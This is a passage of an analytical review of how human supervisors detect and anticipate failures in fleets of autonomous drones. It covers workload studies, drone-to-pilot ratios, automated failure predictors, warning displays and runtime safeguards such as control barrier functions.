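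A small error on the stick can have this effect because it keeps acting until someone corrects it. If the motors produce 2% more lift than the drone needs to hover, it accelerates upwards at about 0.2 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, it climbs 40 m in 20 seconds and 160 m in 40 seconds. A pilot who believes the drone is holding its height may not check its altitude until it has climbed a long way.

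These incidents led the team to develop HIFuzz, which adapts fuzz testing, a way of finding software faults by trying many varied inputs. They ran 700 simulated flights with different modes, throttle positions, winds and simulated pilot actions, then chose 29 for a person to repeat with a real radio controller and a simulated drone. Nineteen of these had a problematic outcome, but the team had looked for abnormal and borderline cases, so this isn't a failure rate.

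In one of the 29, the pilot switched a climbing drone to stabilized mode, and it kept flying, reaching a height of 377 m and a distance of more than 550 m before a tester ordered it to land. In three others, the pilot pressed the kill switch, which should stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, as the team wanted. Another flew back to its launch point. The third crashed after what the researchers call a "tug-of-war" between the pilot's command and the drone's autopilot, which had not detected that a person was intervening. The tests also showed that a pilot could use the radio controller to select a mode in which the drone no longer responded to that controller.

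These tests measured how the drone responded to human commands, not whether a supervisor could notice or foresee trouble, because the pilots followed an app's instructions on what to do and when. Some of the drone's responses were new even to the people who had built the system. A supervisor who knew less about the software could hardly have predicted them.

An unexpected response also uses up lead time. If a supervisor needs 3.5 seconds to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the command has the wrong effect, they have to repeat those steps. Even if the second attempt is just as quick, the two attempts take 7 seconds, plus the time before the first command's failure becomes visible. By then the drone may be in a worse position.

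Chambers and colleagues traced the throttle errors to a conflict in the design. By default, the flight controller started the motors only if the throttle was fully down, but the throttle had to be in neutral for a pilot to take control safely. Pilots therefore had to move it during take-off. They almost always remembered, but often left it slightly out of place. The team redesigned the procedure so that a drone could take off with the throttle in neutral, and added an alert for any other position. The team decided that a reminder alone would not be enough, because the pilots made these mistakes under the strain of supervising several drones during take-off.

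## One supervisor and many drones

The Notre Dame pilots left the throttle in the wrong position while supervising several drones at once. A delivery supervisor may have dozens in the air. Researchers on ground robots developed a formula for how many vehicles one person can handle, and a newer view is that the number hardly matters for drones that need almost no help. Both the formula and this view mostly concern how busy the supervisor is, but a supervisor with time to spare can still not foresee a failure, or even notice one.

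### Neglect time, interaction time and waiting time

The formula uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the supervisor can give each of the five others its 2 minutes, but this leaves the supervisor no free time. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) cites earlier research suggesting that interactions should take up no more than 70% of a person's time. Four drones would need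 8 minutes in every 12, or 67%, so the practical limit in this example is four.

Drones also don't take turns. If two need help at the same moment, one has to wait, and Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of waiting. A drone may wait while the supervisor works out what to do about it, while the supervisor is busy with another drone, or because the supervisor hasn't realised that it needs help. Interaction time already covers the time spent working out a solution, so only the other two are new:

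fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

If drones wait an average of 1 minute in the queue and 2 minutes unnoticed, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3, because 10 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 3.

Time unnoticed is a measure of detection. In Mitchell and colleagues' own experiment, each participant supervised four simulated military drones that had to attack targets on a timetable, and time unnoticed made up most of the total waiting time. They concluded that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit, because the person has to keep track of events on all of them. They also point out that people find a gradual decline harder to notice than a sudden one. This is a problem for anticipation, because gradual failures are the ones a supervisor has the best chance of foreseeing.

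The experiment compared four levels of automation. The highest, which acted unless the person objected, did best on several measures but led to more friendly targets being destroyed by mistake. Participants did worst with a display that forecast when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. They used the forecast to rearrange the schedules of all four drones instead of dealing with the next problem, and were overwhelmed. The display forecast workload rather than failures, but the result shows that a tool for looking ahead can take up attention that it was meant to free.

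For highly autonomous drones, the formula gives a very large number of drones per supervisor. If each drone needs 1 minute of help every 5 hours (300 minutes) and never has to wait, one person can handle 300 ÷ 1 + 1 = 301 drones. If the supervisor takes 9 minutes to notice that a drone needs help, the figure drops to 300 ÷ (1 + 9) + 1 = 31. Even 31 is misleading, because the formula counts a late response only as lost working time. A drone with a lead time of 10 seconds will have crashed long before the 9 minutes are up, however many drones the supervisor has.

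Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, also consider neglect time and interaction time too coarse. These averages don't show how a vehicle's condition changes from moment to moment, or which vehicle a person will turn to next. Their model estimates both, and how long people take to choose, from records of people supervising simulated search-and-rescue vehicles. The choice matters because a supervisor who goes straight to the drone in most trouble will save more drones than an equally quick supervisor who works through the list in order.

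The model assumes that problems on different drones are independent, but bad weather can affect many drones at once. If a supervisor then had to land them one at a time and each command took 10 seconds, the last of 29 drones would wait 4 minutes 40 seconds for its turn, and the last of 76 would wait 12 and a half minutes.

### Watching drones and controlling them

How many drones a person can handle depends heavily on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of simulations with experienced military operators. In the first, five operators only had to monitor the drones' health. They started with five drones, comparing 13 readings for each with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, and the operators noticed a drone leaving its route after 3 minutes on average.

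The researchers then changed the display to mark each reading as normal, warning or fault and to show all the drones together. Operators now noticed most faults early, after an average of 5 seconds, even with ten drones. They were still as slow as before to notice when a drone left its route, until the researchers added an alert that cut the time from 3 minutes to 5 seconds. With that version, operators managed 15 to 17 drones. The software was detecting many of the problems for them by then, so the higher number reflects the display more than the limits of human attention.

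The last version added a graph of how each reading had changed over time, which is the kind of evidence a supervisor would need to foresee a failure. Operators had taken an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault, and with the graph they took under 5 minutes in 95% of cases. But they could now supervise only up to ten drones, because diagnosing a fault took more of their attention than just noticing it. Porat and colleagues used the same five people for every version, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and they didn't test whether anyone could predict a fault with any of the versions.

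When operators had to carry out a mission, the numbers were much lower. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. In a later study, some operators with four video feeds ignored one of them.

Three operators sharing three drones missed fewer vehicles than one operator who had all three drones and some extra software tools. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took longer to settle into the task, 13 minutes instead of 3.5.

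### Why the number might matter little

The researchers who worked with Wing think the usual concern about numbers rests on a type of robot that delivery companies don't use. Adams and colleagues trace it to work on ground robots. Wing's drones respond to unexpected events without help, so adding another drone doesn't add another set of tasks. The pilot mainly has to look over the drones and the surrounding airspace, and people search a display more efficiently as the number of items on it grows. The researchers therefore modelled workload as rising with the logarithm of the number of drones, n:

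workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

where a is the workload of watching one drone. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises this from 2.70a to 3.17a, an increase of 17%. If every drone added the same amount, the increase would be 153%. The 0.5 came from the team's earlier projects rather than from the Wing pilots.

A NASA-sponsored working group on flying several aircraft at once has reached a similar view. Research from the group's July 2025 meeting found that communication requirements changed workload and performance more than the number of drones did, according to the trade site DRONELIFE. The group, formerly called the m:N Working Group after the ratio of people to aircraft, has dropped the ratio from its name (Aptima, *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, 2026).

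### The Oregon State and Wing study

The most direct test of this view is the first phase of a study by Adams and colleagues, reported in August 2024. Seven Wing pilots took part at a company training facility, using Wing's own interface and delivery simulator. The researchers discarded one pilot's results because wrong simulator settings had led him to pause deliveries for most of a session. The remaining six had supervised drones for an average of about three years.

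Each pilot worked two one-hour shifts on the same day over a simulated area around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first shift, they supervised a low number of drones launched from either 10 or 24 sites. In the second, everyone supervised a high number launched from 24 sites. Each shift had six ten-minute periods, always in the same order. Three were quiet. In the other three, one crewed aircraft approached, then two did, which needed watching but not a pause in deliveries, and finally the weather turned bad enough that the pilots should have paused deliveries for the rest of the shift.

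The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. An algorithm turned these into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload and less than 20 meant underload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered three questions about the situation in each period.

| | 10 sites, low number | 24 sites, low number | 24 sites, high number |
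|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Mean workload, from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Mean workload, from pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct awareness answers | 50 of 54 (92.6%) | 50 of 54 (92.6%) | 104 of 108 (96.3%) |

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and never came near overload. There were exceptions in particular periods. For example, when two crewed aircraft approached, having more drones raised workload slightly, mostly in the later minutes. The team's computer model had predicted scores of about 78 with the low number of drones and 92 with the high number, both well into overload. Adams and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the limits of the modelling tool and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job.

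Pilots averaged 76 drones in the air, but the number fell from about 90 in the first week of testing to 62 in the second. The researchers could not find out why. Workload was similar in both weeks, which supports their view.

The order of the shifts is a bigger problem. Every pilot had the high number of drones second, after an hour of practice, and practice clearly reduced workload. In the first shift with 24 sites, the mean workload score fell from 34 in the first quiet period to 25 in the third, far more than any difference between the conditions. Practice could therefore have hidden an increase caused by the extra drones. By the third quiet period, the mean was about 25 in both low-number conditions and 28 in the high-number condition. That difference is well within the normal variation between readings, but it is in the direction the older theory predicts.

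The eye-tracking data suggest another reason why the number of drones made so little difference. The pilots spent 71% of their time looking at the four displays on the one showing crewed aircraft, and only 24% on the one showing their own drones. Their job was largely to watch for other people's aircraft, whose number does not depend on how many drones a company is flying.

Pilots also did not look at the drone display for longer when more drones were flying. They looked at it for about 11.4 minutes in an average low-number shift and about 9.6 minutes in an average high-number shift. Divided by the mean number of drones in flight, that is about 24 seconds per drone in the first case and 8 seconds in the second. One glance can take in many drones, so a pilot may well have seen more than these figures suggest. But a pilot probably needs to look at a particular drone to spot that it has missed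 a turn or is losing charge too quickly.

### What the awareness questions measured

No drone misbehaved in any of the trials, and pilots could only pause deliveries. The researchers left out the pilots' other main option, the "land now" command, because pilots rarely use it and the study focused on monitoring and the first response. The study therefore can't show whether a pilot with 76 drones would foresee or notice that one of them was failing, or would land it in time.

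The score of over 92% also calls for caution. The first question, asked two minutes into each period, was which crewed aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic display the pilot considered the most erratic. If no aircraft was posing a problem at the time, any crewed aircraft on the display counted as correct. In the period with a single approaching aircraft, that aircraft appeared after about two and a half minutes on average, so many pilots answered before it appeared and would have been marked correct for naming any crewed aircraft.

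The other two questions were about the future. One was the three-minute question described earlier, and the other asked whether the pilot expected the system's "operability" to change in the next two minutes. Again, the right answer was usually "no". One pilot answered "maybe" when two crewed aircraft were due and the first was already on the display. The researchers marked this wrong because the scenario did not call for a pause, although they accepted that it might be partly correct. "Maybe" was a reasonable forecast, because the pilot could see an aircraft that might force a pause and could not know how the researchers had scripted the scenario.

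The overall score is a poor measure of anticipation. Each shift had 18 questions, 12 of them about the future. A pilot who always named an acceptable aircraft, always answered "no" about the future, and never noticed the bad weather would get only two questions wrong, the ones about the future in the weather period. That pilot would score 16 out of 18, or 89%, compared with the 93% that the real pilots scored in their first shift.

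Bad weather was the one event that required action. The weather report appeared just over two minutes into the last period, and the researchers asked their first question about the future about two minutes later. Four of the six pilots in the low-number shifts had not paused deliveries by then and answered incorrectly. Three of them also got the next question wrong, more than five minutes after the report appeared. The pilots answered 5 of 12 questions about the future correctly in this period, the only one in which "no" was not automatically right. Even these questions tested detection, since the answer depended on whether the pilot had already seen the weather report and paused deliveries.

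Such a delay would do more harm with more drones in the air, even if the pilot were no busier. If each flight lasts 12 minutes, a company needs about 2.4 take-offs a minute to keep 29 drones in the air. A pilot who missed a high-wind report for 5 minutes 40 seconds would let about 14 more drones take off, unless the software stopped them. If the company kept 76 drones in the air, about 36 more would take off in that time.

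### The researchers' explanation and conclusion

Adams and colleagues attribute the weather errors partly to briefing. They began telling pilots when to expect a weather update only after the first two had taken part. Pilots were also unfamiliar with the display. Wing's usual weather tools show real conditions, which the researchers couldn't alter, so they put the coded report on a slide instead. Pilots might have noticed the change sooner with the tools they use every day.

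Five of the six pilots answered more questions correctly in the second shift, when they supervised the high number of drones. The study attributes this to learning, since the first shift had probably taught them to check the weather. This explanation is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that more drones made the pilots less aware. But it also means that the second shift shows how pilots cope with an event they have recently experienced. A rare failure is more like the first shift, because the supervisor may never have seen one before.

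Adams and colleagues conclude that none of the conditions harmed the pilots' performance, and that the results "debunk the traditional theory" about the number of drones one person can supervise. The evidence on workload is fairly good. The pilots stayed engaged, looked at the relevant displays, and had attention to spare with more than twice as many drones. The study is also more realistic than most research on the subject, because it used working pilots and the company's own interface. But it tested only six pilots, and none of their drones failed, so it is not enough to overturn a theory about how well people supervise drones in general. Adams and colleagues had predicted that the conditions would make little difference, and they described the study as a baseline for a second phase.

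That second phase was to vary factors the researchers expected to matter more, such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it. No results appear to be public. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*, a summary from October 2025, repeats that the number of drones and the unexpected events had little effect on performance. Members of the team also published a modelling paper, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, and other visual and cognitive demands seemed to explain the changes in workload. Neither publication covers how supervisors respond when a drone goes wrong.

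The same simulator could test that. The researchers could make one drone drift slowly towards the edge of its permitted area, and compare how soon pilots notice with 30 drones in the air and with 76. To measure anticipation, they could freeze the simulation before the drift begins and ask the pilots which drone is most likely to need help. Half the pilots would need to start with 76 drones, so that practice did not favour one condition.

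### A swarm of 100 robots and four aircraft over a fire

Adams has also studied much larger groups. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one "swarm commander" at a time directed ground robots and small drones through mock towns on military training sites. The project deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. The commander chose a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it rather than steering each vehicle.

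Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports on the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles. Sensors showed that the commanders' workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm. But the exercise measured workload and mission success, and a swarm can succeed even if it loses several robots that nobody was watching. A delivery company can't accept such losses, because each drone that falls could hit someone.

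In another simulation, certified pilots had more difficulty with only four aircraft. These were large uncrewed aircraft that flew from an airport with no control tower to drop water or fire retardant on a wildfire. The pilots had to send each one out when the official coordinating the aircraft told them to, reply by radio, listen to the pilots of crewed aircraft, and change flight paths to avoid collisions. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that they supervised the four aircraft successfully even in complex situations, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two arrived at the same time from distant places.

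Distance mattered in the Wing study too. In the high-number shifts, the two crewed aircraft were far apart, and pilots spent 17% more time looking at the screens and their surroundings than when there was only one crewed aircraft. Adams and colleagues think the distance was a more likely cause than the extra drones. A pilot can watch two aircraft together if they are close on the map, but otherwise has to look away from one to check the other. A pilot would have the same problem with two failing drones at opposite ends of a city.

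Both studies support the claim that the number of aircraft is a poor guide to how hard the job is. The wildfire pilots supervised far fewer drones than the pilots in the Wing study but had far more to do for each one. However, the difficult event in both studies involved other aircraft, so neither tested whether pilots could foresee a failure of their own drones.

### Operating ratios

Companies still advertise the ratio of people to drones, and rules still restrict it. ASSURE's *Establish pilot proficiency requirements for multi UAS components*, a project page from a group of universities that does research for the FAA, describes US small-drone rules that bar one person from operating several aircraft at once. A company working under those rules would need special permission to have one person operate more than one. Wing's own figure of one pilot for every 32 aircraft is close to the low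 number of aircraft in the Oregon State study. In that condition, four of the six pilots were slow to respond to the weather.

For larger aircraft, the ratios under study are much smaller. Ryan's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation by NASA and Wisk, which is developing an autonomous aircraft. One person on the ground supervised three aircraft flying under instrument flight rules, which require pilots to follow clearances from air traffic control. The simulation was research, and no regulator had approved the ratio. If communication affects workload more than the number of aircraft does, as the NASA working group found, three aircraft that each need clearances could keep a supervisor busier than 32 delivery drones that need none.

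## Automatic warnings and safeguards

A supervisor with dozens of drones in the air can spend only seconds on each one, but onboard software can read every rotor speed and steering command many times a second. It might therefore predict some failures that people cannot. The software can warn the supervisor and leave the decision to them, or it can use a runtime safeguard, which automatically overrides or limits the drone's controller when the drone is about to break a safety condition.

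The UPS system has both warnings (the yellow and red symbols on its radar display) and a safeguard (the parachute). A warning has to leave the supervisor enough time to notice it, understand it, decide and send a command, which took 3.5 seconds in the braking example. A safeguard skips those steps, so a prediction that comes two seconds before the last moment at which braking still works is too late for a warning but early enough for a safeguard.

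### Predicting collisions from heading commands

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, describe Superialist, a program that predicts dangerous flying from a drone's heading commands. They built it for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. An obstacle-avoidance module changes PX4's planned route when the camera shows something in the way. The drone's only camera faces forward, so the drone has to turn to look for a way round. If the module keeps changing the path, the commanded heading swings back and forth. The researchers call this inconsistency "decision uncertainty".

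Superialist uses only the module's output, so it needs no knowledge of how the module works.

1. It records the commanded heading about five times a second and corrects the false jump that appears when a turning drone passes from 180 to −180 degrees.
2. It divides the readings into overlapping five-second windows, with a new one every 2.5 seconds. It subtracts each window's average, so that only the turning counts and not the direction of flight.
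3. It passes each window through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the network only on periods in which the drone would stay more than 3 m from any obstacle for the next 50 seconds. It therefore rebuilds ordinary heading patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.
4. It measures the difference between the real window and the rebuilt one.
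5. It averages that error over four consecutive windows, because even a normal turn at a waypoint causes a brief peak. If the average exceeds a set threshold, it issues a warning.

The researchers tested Superialist on simulated flights past box-shaped obstacles, which a search program had positioned to make the flights difficult. Three of the researchers labelled each flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path with a high risk of collision, and as safe otherwise. One set of test flights was new and more varied, and the other came from an earlier study.

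| | New flights | Flights from the earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Total flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights with a warning (recall) | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
| Safe flights with a warning | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Share of warnings that were right (precision) | 43% | 74% |
| Average time from first warning until the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle | 50.2 s | 42.4 s |
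| Average distance from obstacles at first warning | 3.45 m | 3.72 m |

Recall is the same as the hit rate. Combined with the false-alarm rate, it gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 on the new flights and 2.4 on the older ones. The new flights were more varied, so their lower figure is a reason to expect weaker results in the real world.

The average lead of over 40 seconds depends on how slowly these drones approached the obstacles. In one flight, the first warning came about 90 seconds after take-off and the drone entered the unsafe area at about 300 seconds. In between, it hovered in a confined space, turning from side to side. A drone cruising at 15 m/s would cover 3.6 m in about a quarter of a second and 37.5 m between Superialist readings. The method is better suited to a drone that slows down and searches for a path, such as one inspecting a building, than to one flying fast towards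 a crane its sensors have missed.

Better detection of uncertainty would not solve the main problem, which is that uncertainty is an unreliable sign of danger. Superialist already detected uncertain flying with a precision of 90% or more and a recall of 84% to 93%. But the drone often hesitated and then found a safe way through, and in 11% to 36% of the unsafe flights it chose a dangerous path without showing clear uncertainty. Even a perfect detector of uncertainty would have predicted unsafe flights with a precision of only 50% on the new flights and 74% on the older ones.

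These precision figures also depend on the share of unsafe flights in the tests, which was 13% to 25%. If only 1 flight in 1,000 were unsafe, as in the earlier base-rate example, about 1 warning in 200 would be correct at the recall and false-alarm rates measured on the new flights, and about 1 in 120 at those measured on the older flights. A supervisor who sees 160 flights an hour would get about 17 false warnings an hour and one real failure about every six hours. By the end of a shift, the supervisor would have good reason to stop believing the warnings.

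Routine flights would probably produce fewer false warnings than these deliberately difficult ones. False warnings also matter less if the drone's response causes little disruption. Hovering for a few seconds after each warning causes only a short delay, whereas landing may block a street.

The tests show that software can anticipate some collisions by detecting the hesitant flying that comes before them. The tests didn't include wind, moving obstacles or a supervisor. Khatiri and colleagues suggest sending the warnings to a remote pilot, but their results don't show whether the pilot would respond correctly or in time.

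### Critical slowing down

A drone can also lose control with no obstacle nearby, when its controller starts to amplify small wobbles instead of correcting them. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) predicts this using an idea from ecology, that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Researchers have also used this slowing to study seizures, disease outbreaks and traffic jams.

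A simple model shows how to measure it. Suppose a drone's wobble changes from one reading to the next according to

next wobble = a × present wobble + new disturbance

If a is 0.5, a disturbance halves at each reading and is almost gone after ten. If a is 0.95, about 60% of it remains after ten readings, and if a is 1, it never dies away. An analyst can estimate a by correlating the signal with a copy of itself shifted by one reading. This measure, the lag-1 autocorrelation, rises towards 1 as the system approaches instability.

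Van Beers and colleagues record the rotor speeds of a four-rotor drone 500 times a second. From these, they calculate how hard the rotors are working to roll, pitch and turn the drone, and remove slow trends. Then they compute the autocorrelation of the result over the last tenth of a second. A detector compares recent autocorrelation values with those from normal flight and those expected near loss of control, and estimates the probability that the drone is losing control.

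To forecast when a drone will lose control, the researchers run three copies of the detector, each with a different time window. On one of their drones, the windows covered the last 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds. As trouble builds up, the copy with the shortest window usually triggers first. The researchers set the longest window so that its copy triggers at about the moment the drone loses control. When the 0.3-second copy triggers, the software therefore initially forecasts that 1.2 seconds remain. If the 1-second copy then triggers sooner than expected, the trend is accelerating, and the software shortens the forecast.

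The researchers applied the method to recordings of real flights by four small drones, which included 91 losses of control. In 83 of these, an earlier team had deliberately made the drone spin so fast that it became unstable. The researchers counted control as lost when the drone tilted past 90 degrees. The other eight were "flyaways", in which a drone climbs rapidly and uncontrollably.

On one of the spinning drones, the method detected all 34 losses of control before they happened and gave false alarms on 2 of 11 normal flights. Most detections came before the drone had tilted 50 degrees. The same drone routinely tilted past 70 degrees in normal aggressive flying, so a person watching its tilt would have had little reason to expect a crash.

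The method also needed no examples of the failure. When the researchers replaced their data on loss of control with the assumption that the autocorrelation would lie between 0.9 and 1, the method still detected all 34 cases, only slightly later. With few changes to its settings, it also detected all eight flyaways on two other drones. On one drone, it gave a false alarm on 1 of 13 normal flights. On the other, false alarms followed bursts of rotor oscillation that often led to flyaways, so some may have been signs of real trouble that went no further. The recordings contain too few normal flights to show how often the method would raise a false alarm in routine use.

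The earliest forecasts came 0.9 seconds before the loss of control. On the smallest drone, the average was about 0.44 seconds. Its controller runs 4,000 times a second, so it could make about 1,760 corrections in that time. A supervisor who needs 3.5 seconds to respond could not act in time, and the delay on a slow link could use up the whole 0.44 seconds, so these forecasts are useful only to an automatic safeguard.

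It is still unknown whether a safeguard could use these warnings to save the drone. Van Beers and colleagues think they leave enough time, but their method neither identifies the cause of the instability nor chooses a correction. It also can't predict a bird strike or a sudden motor stoppage, because these failures don't develop gradually. However, it could reveal a problem that the controller is still masking by compensating for it, the kind of camouflaged failure that worried Bainbridge.

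### How warnings change what people watch

Even a timely warning can have side effects on the person receiving it. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with novices who supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to leave its planned path. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, it either stopped completely or found its own way back. In half of the sessions, an orange icon appeared in a list beside the map as soon as a robot left its path. In the other half, participants had to notice the deviation on the map.

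The researchers analysed results from 21 people, after excluding one who preferred to watch and never intervened. With six robots, the median number that stopped was zero with warnings and two without. People also redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner with warnings. With three robots, warnings made people about one second quicker but did not significantly change how many robots stopped.

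More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. They watched the list for icons and lost their overview of the other robots. This works as long as the software warns of every failure. If it missed one, the deviation would be visible only on the map, which these participants had mostly stopped watching. The experiment didn't include missed or false warnings, so it can't show how much a missed warning would hurt their performance.

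Many of the participants' interventions may also have been unnecessary. About 81% said they tried to redirect robots themselves rather than wait to see whether the robots would recover. One participant suggested that the display should predict how likely each robot was to recover without help. The orange icon helped supervisors decide where to look, but this prediction would also help them decide whether to act.

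The experiment measured how participants detected problems and reacted to them. The icon appeared after the robot had left its path, so participants didn't have to foresee the deviation, although a quick response could prevent a possible stop. Each session lasted two and a half minutes and contained a problem every five seconds. A warning system for delivery drones would have to keep people's attention for hours, even though most of its warnings would be false.

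### An autopilot that avoids hazards by itself

Instead of warning a person, software can restrict what the drone's controller is able to do. A common way to do this is a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits how fast the drone may approach a danger. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the edge of the danger. They then allow only commands that satisfy

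rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero at the edge and grows with the safety margin. The drone may approach quickly while the margin is large, but has to slow down as it shrinks. The safeguard compares this rule with the command that the controller has requested. If the command breaks the rule, the safeguard replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

For a drone flying towards its geofence, h can be the distance to the fence. If α(h) is h ÷ 3 seconds, the rule becomes

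approach speed ≤ distance ÷ 3 seconds

A drone flying at 15 m/s can keep its speed until it is 45 m from the fence. The speed limit then falls to 10 m/s at 30 m, 5 m/s at 15 m and zero at the fence. This requires braking at up to 5 m/s², the most that the drone in the earlier example could manage. If the engineers had divided the distance by one second instead of three, the limit would have taken effect only 15 m from the fence and required braking at 15 m/s². The drone needs 22.5 m to stop, so it would have crossed the fence even though the calculation looked safe.

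*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) compared an autopilot that used control barrier functions with one that relied on a person to avoid danger. The 28 participants, who were not acting as pilots, sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and identified ships along a coast while the autopilot flew. The aircraft took damage if it entered the ring around any enemy ship.

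The simpler autopilot followed a fixed search pattern, so the participant had to set new waypoints to steer it around the rings. The second autopilot combined a route planner with control barrier functions and avoided the rings by itself. When there were few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage with either autopilot. With more and faster ships, damage rose with the simpler autopilot but generally stayed low with the second. Missions took longer with the second autopilot because it made detours.

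But the safeguard sometimes failed when several rings overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, because no command could satisfy every rule. The autopilot then flew into a ring without giving a warning. Participants could still have steered the aircraft away, but some didn't, and it took damage. Five of the unusually high damage scores came from these failures, and the published plot leaves out five other scores that were even higher. The typical result therefore doesn't show how badly the safeguard could perform.

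Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the failures to intervene as over-reliance on the autopilot. The conditions for complacency were present, because participants had other work and the safeguard usually succeeded. Trust fell after a failure, too late to prevent it. An alarm that sounded when the calculation found no safe command would have been a simple improvement, although it might have come too late for some participants to act.

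The safeguard's effect on situation awareness is less clear. With many ships, 70% of participants answered the awareness question correctly with the simpler autopilot and 44% with the one that avoided hazards. But one question was about how many red targets had appeared, and the other was about which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second may have been harder. Participants also looked at the control display about as much with either autopilot. The study measured damage, mission time and awareness after the event, so it doesn't show how many people foresaw that the aircraft was about to enter a ring.

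### When taking control causes the failure

A safeguard or supervisor can avoid the immediate danger and still leave the drone worse off. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, described earlier, used simulated human overrides to examine why returning control is risky. About 65% of the standard controller's flights failed after a brief override but would have succeeded without one.

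The standard controller has a memory because its information is incomplete. In the simulation, it receives the direction and distance of its destination for half a second, then goes without them for four seconds. It also receives data on only the nearest traffic, with delays and gaps. During an override, the controller keeps updating its memory, but based on a path that someone else is choosing. When it regains control, its memory is a less reliable record of what has happened. It may then give a different command, which leads to a different path and different observations, so the disruption can continue.

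To separate the effect of the altered memory from the effect of being moved off course, the researchers transferred the memory of a controller that had just been overridden into an identical drone that had flown undisturbed. The second drone was still on course, but collisions after the transfer rose by 4.6%. The altered memory was therefore enough to cause some harm, although the change in position also contributed.

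Long overrides did more harm than short ones. A single two-second override caused 48% of otherwise successful flights to fail. Two one-second overrides caused 37% to fail, and four half-second overrides caused 30% to fail. Three one-second overrides caused about 35% to fail, even though they lasted longer in total than the single two-second override. The gaps between overrides may have let the controller rebuild a useful memory.

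Clearing the controller's memory when control returned made collisions more likely, because it also removed useful information. Giving the controller a signal that an override was taking place, along with the action it would have taken itself, worked better. In tests with scheduled overrides, three controllers designed this way reduced the post-override collision rate from 15% to between 4% and 6%. But one of the three still lost about 47% of its successes, little better than the standard controller, when an automatic supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 m.

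These rates count the flights that an override spoiled but not those it saved, so they don't show that overrides did more harm than good overall. In heavy traffic, almost any change of path exposes a drone to different encounters, some of them worse. The comparison between controllers is stronger evidence. With 40 human-interrupted flights for each controller, the gap between 65% for the standard controller and 21% to 25% for the redesigned ones is probably not due to chance, but the differences among the redesigned ones could be. One operator made all the human interruptions, in a flat simulation 20 m across.

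The problem affects drones that depend on a learned memory of recent traffic. If a false warning leads to an unnecessary override, it can cause a flight that was going well to fail, not just delay it briefly. A UPS drone that pauses with Hold and then resumes a fixed route doesn't depend on such a memory, so it avoids this problem.

### Does a good predictor make the supervisor unnecessary?

If software can predict a failure and a suitable response exists, it seems better for the software to trigger a safeguard directly than to warn a person. A person takes several seconds to react and may miss the warning or choose a poor response. As predictors improve, supervisors will have fewer failures left to catch.

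For fast failures, this argument is strong. Nobody can act on a forecast made only 0.44 seconds ahead, so a supervisor can't help between the forecast and the correction. For slower failures, the argument holds only if the designers know the right response in advance. A drone that has to land early could come down in a park, on a roof or in a road, and a supervisor may know that the park is full of children.

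Supporters of human supervision can reply that neither the predictor nor its designers will predict every failure. A control barrier function keeps a drone away from the obstacles included in its calculation. If the drone's sensors miss a crane in its path, the calculation will leave the crane out, and the drone will fly into it while satisfying every rule. The autopilot over the coast had a rule for each ring but no response for when those rules conflicted. The Notre Dame team had set up a geofence without deciding what the drone should do if its own route crossed the boundary.

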